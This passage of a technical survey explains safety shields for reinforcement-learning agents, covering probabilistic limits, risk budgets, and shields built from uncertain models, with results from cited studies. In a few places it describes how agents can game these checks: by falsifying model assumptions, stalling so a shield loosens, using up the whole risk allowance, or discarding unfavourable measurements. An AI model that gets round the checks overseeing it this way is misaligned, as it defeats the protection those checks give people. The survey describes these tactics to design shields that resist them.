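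- Now imagine a second tank that follows the same model, in which every change the model allows is equally likely. Any finite sequence of allowed changes then has a positive probability. For three rises of 2 litres in a row, it is (1/3)³, or about 4 percent.
- This second tank fits the model and everything the shield has observed so far, so the shield cannot rule out that it is guarding this tank.

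A shield that allowed the action would therefore fail with positive probability in some environment that fits its model, so any shield that is correct for all such environments must block it.

The proof does not depend on how likely the dangerous sequence is in the real tank. The shield blocks the action even if three seconds of full inflow without outflow would happen only once in a century. A designer willing to accept a small risk needs a model with probabilities.

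### When the world departs from the model

Suppose a pipe bursts, and the tank loses 4 litres in one second while the valve is closed. The model allows a loss of at most 1 litre, so the game moves to the paradise state. Every continuation from there counts as a win for the system player, so every action keeps the game in the winning region. The shield therefore permits any action, including closing the valve at 2 litres or opening it at 99. The game never leaves the paradise state, so the shield no longer restrains the agent even if the leak stops a second later.

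A failure of the model has to count as a win. If it counted as a loss, the environment player could win every game by picking an impossible reading, and the winning region would always be empty. The failure is also easy to detect, since the game reaches the paradise state only if the model is wrong. A designer can use that event to trigger an alarm or switch to a backup controller.

An agent that can make the model fail poses a further danger. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that a system can satisfy a rule of the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold" by making the assumptions false. In the paper's example, a coach can fulfil such a contract either by winning the match or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. The paper suggests additional goals for synthesis, such as having the system help the environment meet the assumptions where possible.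 *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) accepts an assumption only if the system cannot trivially falsify it.

With a correct model of the tank, this can't happen, because no sequence of actions leads to the paradise state. But if the model is wrong about a situation the agent can bring about, nothing in the shield keeps the agent away from it.

In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to trained agents when an assumption fails. In one task, an agent controls a pump in a mine. The pump must run after a high-water reading and must be off after a methane reading, because running it could cause an explosion. The model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules.

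During training the assumption held, and agents with a shield that enforced both rules complied every time. In the test, high water and methane could coincide, and the same agents' success rate fell to zero. Georgescu and colleagues then added a program that detects broken assumptions. It pauses the agent, weakens the assumption to fit what happened, and computes a new shield. If no shield exists under the weaker assumption, it weakens the rule as well. With this repair, the agents complied every time and earned almost the same reward as agents with the fixed shield (−765 against −747).

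That perfect score measures compliance with the *repaired* rule, which no longer requires pumping when methane is present. The mine may therefore flood during a methane leak without any violation. This is probably the right priority, but allowing the pump to run despite methane would also have removed the contradiction, so a person should review such a repair before relying on it.

The second task was the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. In the model, oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it fell twice as fast after reaching a threshold.

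| Shield | Success in training | Success in test | Reward in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from the original model | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Repaired during the test | 100% | 100% | 58.8 |
| Computed from the correct model | 100% | 100% | 75.6 |

One wrong number in the model made the original shield useless. The repair kept the oxygen rule unchanged and dropped only some of the requirements to reach divers, which the submarine could no longer meet safely. But a repair can begin only after the assumption has visibly failed, and a system in flight may not be able to pause to wait for a new shield.

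### Why "eventually" needs something else

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts safety with *liveness*, which means that good things eventually happen. A shield can enforce a safety rule because every violation has a last moment when some action could still have prevented it, whereas a liveness rule has no such moment.

Suppose the tank is half full and no water flows out. An agent that keeps the valve closed forever breaks the rule "the valve eventually opens", but at every second it could still open the valve later, so the shield never has an action to block.

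Corsi and colleagues state the difference in terms of permissiveness. If an enforceable safety rule has any shield, it has a single most permissive one. If two shields both keep the tank safe, they can be combined into one that permits any action either of them permits. Every step then leads to a safe state that at least one of them covers, so the combined shield is also safe. Combining all safe shields this way gives the most permissive one.

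This fails for liveness. Controllers that open the valve within 10, 100 or 1,000 seconds all satisfy the rule. A controller that permits everything any such controller permits therefore sets no upper limit on the delay, and the agent can wait forever.

A rule with a deadline is a safety specification, so a shield can enforce "the valve opens within 60 seconds" by counting down and forcing the action at the last safe moment. This works only for goals the agent can achieve whatever the environment does. A shield could not enforce "the level reaches 90 litres within an hour", because in the model the outflow can match the inflow for the whole hour.

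A weaker option is to keep the goal achievable. Georgescu and colleagues do this with a restricted form of LTL called GR(1), in which a rule lists assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the system. Both lists can include conditions that must hold again and again, written GF p. Their shield blocks actions that would make such a goal impossible, but it doesn't force the agent to pursue it.

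Even this can require extra assumptions. For the mine, Georgescu and colleagues wanted every period of high water to end eventually. Methane could prevent this by never clearing, so they had to assume that there would always be another methane-free period of at least two steps. They discovered that they needed this assumption when their software showed that no shield existed without it.

A shield enforces only safety, so an agent can obey it without achieving anything. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car in Singapore that comes up behind a badly parked vehicle. One official handbook advises leaving a gap of one metre when passing, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. On a narrow road, the car can follow both rules only by staying behind the parked vehicle indefinitely.

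### How the shield grows

The number of states in the shield is the number in the rule's automaton times the number in the model. A rule about single moments, such as "the level stays between 1 and 99", needs only one safe automaton state, so the shield is as large as the model. The three-second requirement multiplies the size by six. A 60-second requirement would multiply it by 120, giving a shield with 12,000 states.

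Adding more objects increases the number of combinations even faster. If one agent controlled two such tanks and a single shield covered both, there would be 600 × 600 = 360,000 combinations, and with three tanks there would be 216 million. If the tanks don't affect each other, a designer can avoid this by giving each its own shield.

The rule can also be slow to process. Georgescu and colleagues note that the time for synthesis from an arbitrary LTL formula grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length n, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ in the worst case. GR(1) formulas avoid this because synthesis from them takes only polynomial time in the size of the game. But the game can have a state for every combination of its yes-or-no variables, which is more than a million states for 20 variables.

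Shields are practical because the model can omit everything the rule doesn't mention. The *Seaquest* agent of Alshiekh and colleagues saw the full screen, while its shield tracked only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. Their driving shield tracked only which walls were less than 60 pixels away. On an ordinary desktop computer, synthesis took 2 seconds each for the driving task and a 9 by 9 grid world, and less than a second for the tank. These models were small, so the times are little guide to how long synthesis would take for larger ones.

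A shield with memory also affects the learner. At 50 litres, the agent may close the valve only if it has been open for three seconds, which the agent can't tell from the water level alone. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, so that the usual convergence guarantees carry over.

### Rules about numbers

The tank's automaton sorts water levels into a few classes and then works only with yes-or-no statements. This approach can fail when several statements concern the same number. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a car engine whose air-fuel ratio may deviate from its target by less than 20 percent in one mode and by less than 2 percent in another.

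Suppose the engine is in the stricter mode and the deviation is 30 percent. Both "less than 20 percent" and "less than 2 percent" are false, and the rule requires the second to be true. A shield that changes as little as possible sets the second statement to true and leaves the first false. Any deviation below 2 percent is also below 20 percent, so the engine cannot carry out the correction. Wu and colleagues solved this by removing such impossible combinations from the game before computing the shield.

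Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) present a more general method in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*. LTL modulo theories is LTL in which the basic statements can be formulas about numbers, such as x + y ≤ 1.53. The method translates the rule into a yes-or-no version that a system can enforce if and only if it can enforce the original, then computes a shield for this version with the usual tools. When the shield has to correct an output, a solver finds a number that fits. For example, if the output must exceed both 2 and an input of 5, the solver may replace a proposed 4 with 6.

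On the 13 rules that Wu and colleagues used, the new method took 0.16 milliseconds on average to produce an output, compared with 0.56 for the older one. Both would be fast enough for most machines, so the greater advantage is that the new method also handles other kinds of arithmetic, including whole numbers and some non-linear formulas.

Rodríguez and colleagues build shields from either a single winning strategy or the full winning region. A shield from a single strategy is quicker to compute, but it also corrects safe outputs that differ from that strategy. A shield from the full region is more permissive, so it intervenes less, but the computation takes longer and doesn't always finish.

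### Rules that change during operation

A robot that explores an unknown building discovers obstacles as it goes, so the places it must avoid keep changing. Computing a new shield after each discovery may take too long. Preparing a shield in advance for every possible arrangement is infeasible, since a visible area of 20 by 20 cells has 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements of blocked and free cells.

Corsi and colleagues instead prepare one shield per cell, which only keeps the robot out of that cell. When the robot sees which cells are blocked, the program permits only the actions that the shields for those cells all permit. This can create dead ends, because one shield may permit only a left turn where another permits only a right turn. The program removes these states, then any state from which the robot can no longer avoid them, as when computing a winning region. The result is the most permissive shield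 for the combined rule, but the program reaches it faster because the separate shields have already excluded many actions.

The robot's position and heading are continuous, so Corsi and colleagues divide them into cells and treat a cell as unsafe if any part of it touches an obstacle. Smaller cells rule out fewer safe routes but take longer to process. Preparation took about 3 minutes with cells 0.10 units wide and about 19 minutes with cells 0.06 units wide. Adapting the shield then took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, which was up to five times faster than computing a new one.

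That is still slow for a moving robot. The simulated robot made a decision every 0.1 seconds, so a real one with the same computer would often have to wait for its shield.

A new shield may also not cover the robot's current position. When this happens, Corsi and colleagues have the robot keep using the old one. They treat everything outside the visible area as an obstacle, so each shield can keep the robot safe within the area it already knows. They prove that this method prevents collisions and always leaves the robot an action, as long as the obstacles don't move. In their simulations, however, the robot sometimes got stuck.

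## Shielding when outcomes are random

The shields described so far treat an outcome as either possible or impossible, and ignore how likely it is. Suppose a gust has a one-in-a-million chance of pushing a drone one cell sideways. A classical shield keeps the drone out of every cell next to a building. In a street with buildings on both sides, the drone has no permitted action left. If every action carries some risk, the winning region is empty.

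A shield can fall back on the least dangerous actions, but it may then block almost everything else. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues tested such a shield on a 5 by 3 grid with slippery cells and a pit. Without a shield, a reward-seeking agent had a 12.5 percent chance of falling into the pit. The shield reduced this to zero, but left only 2 percent of the agent's choices unchanged.

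### A limit on the probability of harm

A *probabilistic specification* requires the probability of ever reaching a bad state to be at most a small limit ν, such as 1 percent. The classical specification is the special case ν = 0.

To enforce the limit, a program first computes the lowest risk V(s) that any policy can achieve from each state s. For a bad state, V(s) = 1. For every other state,

V(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

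where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all s′. The program starts with V = 0 for all states that aren't bad and applies the equation repeatedly. If the result for the starting state exceeds ν, no policy can meet the specification.

The estimates rise towards the true values, so a program that stops early underestimates the risk. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) therefore use an algorithm that also computes an upper bound on the risk, and build their shield from that bound.

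### Comparing an action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced the *δ-shield*, which compares each action with the safest one available. The risk of an action is the probability of reaching a bad state if the agent takes it and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if

δ · (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action).

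With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. If δ is 0.5 and the safest action has a risk of 1 percent, the agent may take any action with a risk of up to 2 percent.

The comparison is relative because some states are dangerous whatever the agent does. If the safest action in a state has a 3 percent risk, a fixed limit of 1 percent would permit no action there. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that uses a fixed limit but, when no action meets it, permits actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

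A δ-shield has the opposite problem when a risk-free action exists. The right-hand side is then zero, so the shield blocks every action with any risk, just as a classical shield does. This happened in all four of Heck and colleagues' test environments. They also tried an additive version, which permits any action whose risk is at most δ above the lowest.

Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead because, over an unlimited future, the risk often reaches 100 percent whatever the agent does, and errors in the model add up. In their tests on Pac-Man, the shield raised the share of training games won from 4 to 84 percent on a small map with one ghost, but only from 1 to 7 percent with three ghosts. On the largest map, with four ghosts, neither the shielded nor the unshielded agent won a game. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man, although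 the shielded agent still scored more points.

Even this limited calculation took over five hours for the largest map. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) calculated the risks during operation instead of for every state in advance. For example, while a robot drives down a corridor, the program evaluates its options at the next junction.

### How small risks add up

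A δ-shield evaluates each action separately, on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. But the agent may take another risk at the next step, and the shield will evaluate that separately too.

An example from Heck and colleagues could describe a three-part drone flight. On each of the first two parts, the drone can choose a slow route with no risk or a fast route with a 10 percent risk of a crash. The last part carries an unavoidable 10 percent risk. The limit ν on the crash risk for the whole flight is 20 percent.

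| Fast routes taken | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% |
| Two | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 27.1% |

The drone may therefore take one fast route, but not both. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 permits both, because on each of the first two parts it compares a risk of 19 percent for the fast route with 10 percent for the slow one, and half of 19 is less than 10. To permit only one, a shield must record whether the drone has already taken a fast route.

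Total risk grows with the length of the task. If each of 500 steps carries an independent risk of 0.1 percent, the total is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. Keeping the total below 1 percent would require a limit of about 0.002 percent per step. A shield with this limit would also prevent an agent from taking a single risk of 0.1 percent, even if it took none afterwards.

Jansen and colleagues mention a more cautious calculation, which assumes the agent will make the worst possible choices after the current action. A fixed limit on this worst-case risk gives a guarantee, but it can leave the agent with no permitted action.

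### Why no shield can have both guarantees

A shield with memory can handle the three-part flight, but memory doesn't solve the problem in general. Heck and colleagues consider two properties that a designer would want:

- *Safety:* whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded agent reaches a bad state with probability at most ν.
- *Maximal permissiveness:* if a policy already meets the limit, the shield never changes its choices.

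A classical shield has both when ν = 0. Heck and colleagues prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield has both.

In their example, chance sends the agent left or right at a fork with equal probability. Each branch offers a safe action, which always avoids the bad state, and a risky action, which always leads to it. The overall probability of reaching the bad state must not exceed 50 percent. The agent can therefore take the risky action on one branch, for a total risk of 50 percent, but not on both, which would raise the risk to 100 percent.

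Suppose a shield has both properties, and the agent intends to take the risky action on both branches. The shield must then change the agent's choice on at least one branch.

1. If the shield changes the choice on the left, consider a second agent that takes the risky action on the left and the safe one on the right. Its risk is 50 percent, so the shield should leave it alone. But when the two agents arrive on the left, they have the same history and propose the same action. The shield therefore changes the second agent's choice too, and isn't maximally permissive.
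2. If the shield leaves the choice on the left unchanged, it must change the one on the right. A third agent takes the safe action on the left and the risky one on the right, also with a risk of 50 percent. The shield can't distinguish this agent from the first one on the right, so it again interferes with a safe policy.

Both cases contradict the assumption, so no such shield exists. More memory or computing power would not help, because the agent visits only one branch in each run, and whether the risky action on the left is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done on the right.

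Adding a random step before the fork extends the argument to other limits. For a limit of 10 percent, this step could lead straight to the bad state with probability 5 percent, to the fork with probability 10 percent and to safety with probability 85 percent. The total risk is 5 percent plus a tenth of the risk at the fork, which is within the limit exactly when the risk at the fork is at most 50 percent.

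### Giving up one guarantee

Heck and colleagues propose several shields that keep one of the two guarantees and weaken the other. The shields differ in their assumptions about branches the agent didn't visit.

The *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken along its path, weighted by the probability of getting that far, and blocks any action that would push the sum above ν − V(start). It never interferes with a safe policy. On the three-part flight it also keeps the total risk within the limit, provided the agent doesn't choose its routes at random. The first fast route adds 9 percentage points of risk, within the allowance of 10, but a second would bring the sum to 17.1, so the shield blocks it. But at the fork, the shield permits the risky action on both branches, because each adds 50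 points, exactly the allowance. If the agent takes the risky action on both, the total risk is 100 percent, twice the limit.

The *pessimistic shield* assumes the worst behaviour everywhere else. It permits only the safest actions until the agent has been careful enough that even the worst possible behaviour from then on would keep the total risk within ν. If the drone starts with a slow route, its total risk can be at most 19 percent, so the shield permits the fast route next. It blocks a fast route at the start, even for a drone that would take the slow one next. At the fork, it permits neither risky action. The shield always keeps the risk within the limit, but it blocks many safe policies.

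A *saturated shield* lies between the two. It guarantees the limit, and permitting any further policy would break that guarantee. The fork has many such shields. One permits the risky action only on the left, and another only on the right. A third allows a randomising agent to take the risky action with a probability of up to 30 percent on the left and up to 70 percent on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but have no general algorithm for computing one.

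They approximate it with an *offline shield*, built from logs of an agent's behaviour. A program starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through the recorded choices one by one. It permits each choice if the highest risk that any agent could then reach is still within ν. At the fork, the program permits whichever risky action comes first in the log and rejects the other. An unimportant early entry can therefore use up the risk allowance that a more useful choice needed.

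The *online shield* does the same during operation. It blocks each new risky choice at first and may permit it from the next episode on. Updating the shield within an episode would be unsafe. If the episode went left, the shield would permit the risky action on the left, and likewise on the right, so the agent could take the risky action in every episode.

The table gives results for a reward-seeking agent on two drone delivery tasks with a limit of 20 percent. The smaller model has 1,859 states and the larger about 87,000. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

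| Shield | Limit guaranteed | Smaller task: risk | Allowed | Larger task: risk | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 24.0% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Classical | Yes | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Additive δ-shield | No | 24.0% | 100% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | No | 24.2% | 100% | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Online | Yes | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |
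| Offline | Yes | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Offline, without memory | Yes | 5.4% | 23.9% | 0% | 16.0% |

The pessimistic shield was no better than the classical one, while the online and offline shields permitted about three to five times as many choices and stayed within the limit. Memory accounted for most of this gain. In a power management task, though, the version without memory did slightly better, because once it approves an action in a state, that approval applies however the agent reached the state.

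The additive δ-shield had no effect on the smaller task. On the larger one, it was more permissive than any shield with a guarantee and still met the limit. A threshold without a guarantee can evidently work well, but someone has to check the resulting risk for each agent and task.

The constructed shields depend on the same situations recurring. When an agent acted at random on the smaller task, the offline shield permitted 72.2 percent of choices even after a million recorded steps, the same share as the classical shield. This is a concern for training because an untrained agent behaves much like a random one. A learning agent also keeps changing its action probabilities, which are part of the history that these shields use. Heck and colleagues tested agents with fixed policies, so it is unclear how much their shields would permit during learning.

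The online shield needed modest computing resources. It handled at least 700 decisions per second, compared with over 2,000 for the classical shield, and used less than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

### Letting the agent divide a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem of the unvisited branch by having the agent commit itself in advance. The agent carries a risk budget q, which starts at ν. With each action a, it also assigns a budget q(s′) to every state s′ that could follow. The shield enforces two conditions:

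- Σ P(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q, so the average of the new budgets can't exceed the current one.
- q(s′) ≥ V(s′), so each state gets at least the budget it needs for its unavoidable risk. (A bad state needs a budget of 1.)

On the three-part flight, the drone starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the fast route first, 0.1 of this covers the possible crash. The remaining 0.1 must cover the 90 percent of cases in which it survives, so its new budget is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A second fast route would require 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the drone takes the slow route first, its budget is still 0.2, and the shield permits the fast route next.

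At the fork, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left branch and 0 to the right, or the other way round, but it has to do so before the branch is determined. The shield then needs only the current budget to check an action.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk never exceeds ν, and that the best policy under this shield earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit, provided V is exact. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that observe only an agent's choices. An ordinary agent doesn't output budgets, so a designer can't simply attach this shield to an existing policy.

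The agent also has more to learn. In grid worlds, a media streaming task and a version of Pac-Man, the shielded agents learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent in most tasks, and much more slowly in two where the direct path ran too close to lava. The shielded agents kept to limits between 0.1 and 5 percent, and earned more reward than two standard methods that learn to satisfy a constraint.

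### Weighting actions by their safety

A different approach makes dangerous actions less likely instead of forbidding them. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, write the safety rules as a probabilistic logic program. It combines rules, such as "moving into an obstacle causes a crash", with uncertain facts, such as an 80 percent chance that an obstacle is ahead. From these it computes P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shielded policy is

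π⁺(a|s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a|s) / Σ P(safe | s, b) · π(b|s),

where the sum runs over all actions b. This is the agent's original policy conditioned on the action being safe.

| Action | Original probability | Probability of being safe | Shielded probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 60% | 0.2 | 24% |
| Left | 20% | 0.9 | 36% |
| Right | 20% | 1.0 | 40% |

In this example, the shield raises the chance of a safe step from 50 to 77 percent. But the agent still flies forward about a quarter of the time, even though it will probably crash when it does. This type of shield removes only actions whose safety probability is exactly zero, so it isn't a hard limit like a mask. However, it can work with uncertain sensor readings, and its formula is differentiable, so policy gradient algorithms can train through it.

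The program usually checks the safety of only the next step, which is too late for an agent that can't stop immediately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to *options*, which are behaviours lasting several steps, such as "drive north to the next intersection". The paper defines the safety of an option as the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. For example, ten steps that are each 99 percent safe give 0.99¹⁰, about 90 percent. The shield then weights options by the same formula it uses for single actions.

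Calculating the expected product would require a model of the environment, so Ascari and colleagues train a second function, a safety critic, to estimate it. After each step of an option, they move the critic's estimate for the previous state towards

P(safe | s, a) · [β + (1 − β) · (estimate for the next state)],

where β is the probability that the option ends in the next state. Information about a danger thus spreads backwards to the states where an agent can still choose another option.

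They tested this in a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On one map, the agent had a 30 percent chance at every step of having to repeat its previous move. The one-step program always rates "stop" as safe, although on this map the agent may keep moving after choosing it. Shielding options led to 98 percent fewer violations than shielding single steps when the critic was trained in advance, and 75 percent fewer when it learned alongside the agent. On a larger map, the agent with one-step shielding never learned to reach the goal, while the agents with shielded options learned to reach it with few violations.

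These are large improvements, but the method gives no upper limit on the risk. Ascari and colleagues prove that an option's safety is well defined and that exact calculation would find it, but their proof doesn't bound the error of a trained network. They also assume correct rules and perfect sensors, and they supply the four options themselves. Training the critic in advance requires experience of the environment, and gathering that experience may cause violations.

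### Choosing a threshold

The limit ν applies to each episode, so the total harm depends on both ν and the number of episodes. With ν = 1 percent, a fleet making 1,000 flights a day could average ten crashes a day and still meet the specification. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore has to decide how much total harm is acceptable and calculate ν from that.

A small risk per episode also adds up during training. In the lava tasks of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, training lasted 200,000 steps and each episode at most 600, so there were at least 333 episodes. Limiting the probability of a fall to 1 percent per episode therefore allows an average of three or more falls during training. Their guarantee that the agent stays "safe" during training means only that this probability stays within the limit.

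No general formula converts the acceptable total risk into a value of δ for a δ-shield, so the designer has to choose a value, measure the shielded agent's risk and adjust. Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening the shield whenever the agent stops making progress and tightening it again afterwards. This can free a stuck agent, but it makes the total risk even harder to predict. An agent could also, in principle, learn to stall because stalling loosens the shield.

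Even a guaranteed limit depends on the probabilities in the model, which are often estimates. It also doesn't distinguish deliberate harm from accidents. At the fork, an agent that deliberately takes the risky action every time it goes left satisfies the specification just as well as one that has an accident half the time. If risky actions earn more reward, a capable agent will tend to use the whole allowance. On the smaller drone task, the reward-seeking agent's risk under the offline shield matched the limit at 1, 5 and 20 percent. The designer should therefore set ν to a rate of harm that would be acceptable in practice, and not count on the agent staying well below it.

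## Building a shield without a reliable model

The shields described so far are built from an environment model that the designer trusts, but in practice the designer often has only part of one. The safety guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on which part is missing, so this section starts with small gaps in the model and ends with agents that have no model or can't tell which state they are in.

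### Unknown probabilities

A designer who knows each action's possible outcomes but not how likely they are can estimate the probabilities by trying each action many times and using the observed frequencies. These estimates can miss rare dangers. If an action has a 1 percent crash risk, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 trials will include no crashes, and the shield would then treat the action as risk-free.

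*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with an interval. If an action causes no crash in N trials, the interval for its crash risk runs from 0 to u, where (1 − u)ᴺ = τ/2 and τ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. All intervals in the model have to contain their true values at the same time, so τ must be smaller in a larger model. To keep the chance of any miss across 1,000 intervals to at most 5 percent, τ is set to 0.005 percent.

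| Trials without a crash | Highest plausible risk, one interval | Highest plausible risk, 1,000 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 65% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.018% | 0.053% |

The program then calculates the lowest achievable risk V(s) as if an adversary chose the worst probabilities within the intervals:

V(s) = min over actions a of max over allowed P of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′).

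The shield is otherwise a risk-budget shield, in which the agent divides its remaining risk among the possible next states. The average of the new budgets must stay within the current budget even under the worst allowed probabilities.

Wide intervals make the shield strict. Suppose the limit on crash risk is 5 percent per flight, the model has 1,000 intervals, and only one action carries any risk. After 100 trials of that action without a crash, its risk could still be 10 percent, so the shield lets the drone choose it with probability at most one half. After 1,000 trials without a crash, the drone may always choose it.

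If the intervals have a joint confidence of 95 percent, every policy the shield allows stays within the risk limit with that same confidence, from the first step of training. If one of the intervals is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, when V is exact, the shield allows as much reward as the best policy that is safe for all probabilities in the intervals. Any remaining loss of reward therefore comes from a lack of data.

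The intervals can't show that an outcome is impossible, because the upper bound u never reaches zero. The designer must either know which outcomes are possible or assume a minimum probability for each possible outcome. With a minimum of 1 percent and 1,000 intervals, an action must produce the same result more than 1,000 times before the method can rule out any other outcome.

In tests on media streaming, a grid world with bombs and Pac-Man, the interval shields met the required safety level at every sample size where the program could build them. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals from small samples were too wide for any shield to meet the limit. With more data, rewards came close to those under a shield built from the true probabilities. Shields built from raw frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit when samples were small or moderate. Each evaluation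 used only 15 episodes, too few to check a small risk limit directly, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.

The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Collecting these samples with a real drone would mean crashing it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took theirs from a simulator.

### Unknown parts of an equation

For many machines, engineers know the form of the equations but not every quantity in them. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that must stop before a point e on the track. If the driver commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants.

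The shield works with bounds on these constants. If B is the strongest braking command, the train is certain to slow down at a rate of at least b = θ_low · B − φ_high. At position x and speed v, it can stop in time if

x + v²/(2b) ≤ e.

The shield permits an acceleration only if this will still hold at the end of the control cycle.

Suppose the train is moving at 20 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. If the designer knows only that θ is at least 0.7 and φ at most 0.2, then b is 0.5 and the train needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.9 and lower the one on φ to 0.1, then b is 0.8 and the stopping distance falls to 250 metres. The train can therefore start braking 150 metres later.

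An expert proves the shield safe once, before the train runs, with symbols in place of the bounds. The proof must show that tighter bounds can only enlarge the set of states the shield considers safe. The shield can therefore still protect the train after a new measurement tightens the bounds, and the program can insert the new bounds without repeating the proof.

Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small probability ε of being wrong. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared. For ε to be one in a million, a bound from a single measurement needs a margin of 0.48 metres per second squared. Averaging 25 measurements reduces the margin to 0.095.

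The shield starts with a total safety budget, such as one in a million, and subtracts ε for every bound it derives from noisy measurements. When the budget runs out, the shield stops updating its bounds from new measurements but keeps using the ones it has. The probability of any violation therefore stays within the budget, however long the train runs. If each training episode gets a fresh budget, the risks add up across episodes.

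The method also handles an unknown function, such as a slope that varies along the track, if the designer knows how fast it can change. Measuring the slope's effect at one point then bounds its effect at nearby points, with a margin that grows with distance.

The agent can learn which measurements to combine and how much of the budget to use on them. An agent rewarded for speed benefits from a looser shield, so it could learn to discard all but the most favourable measurement. Feng and colleagues prevent this by hiding the measured values from the part of the agent that selects measurements. The agent also can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle, because its movements in between may depend on the measured value.

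In four case studies, the shielded agents never crashed. Unshielded agents reached unsafe states during training and, in all but one environment, after it. Agents whose bounds stayed fixed learned worse policies in every case. These results depend on an expert correctly specifying the equations, the type of noise and the initial bounds.

### Dynamics learned from data

When nobody can write down a system's equations, a program can learn to predict its movements. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses *Gaussian processes*, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty. The margin is wide where the program has little data.

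The designer must supply a *backup policy* and a region of states in which this policy keeps the system safe forever. For a cart balancing a pole, the backup policy steers the pole towards upright, and the region contains states close to upright. The agent can leave this region as long as the backup policy could bring the system back. At each step, the shield tests this as follows:

1. It predicts the state that would follow the agent's proposed action.
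2. It predicts up to N steps in total, with the backup policy in control after the first. For each step it computes an ellipsoid, a region that should contain the true state with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. It checks that every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and that the last one lies within the backup region.
4. If the check succeeds, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

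Before the agent acts, the shield has therefore confirmed a way back to safety. If the agent's next proposal fails the test, the backup policy can follow that route. Each step adds at most ε to the total risk, so with ε = 0.01 percent, the chance of no violation over 1,000 steps is at least 90 percent.

The table compares end-of-training results with those of three other methods. One is a shield that has the exact equations and runs on versions of the tasks without noise. The other two, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, train the agent to keep its *average* number of violations low. Each cell gives the return, then the safety probability.

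| Task | Gaussian process shield | Shield with exact equations | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cart at a set speed without dropping the pole | 31 / 100% | 65 / 100% | 152 / 98% | 171 / 81% |
| Drive up a mountain without hitting a wall | 91 / 100% | 81 / 100% | −30 / 99.5% | 73 / 88% |
| Reach a target past an awkwardly placed obstacle | 23 / 100% | 20 / 100% | 15 / 94% | 34 / 0% |
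| Hop forward without falling | 1,000 / 100% | 1,000 / 100% | 1,005 / 98% | 624 / 0% |

The Gaussian process shield reached 100 percent safety in all ten tasks. In seven of them, it had or tied for the highest average return among the methods that were always safe. On the first task in the table, though, its return was less than a fifth of the least safe method's.

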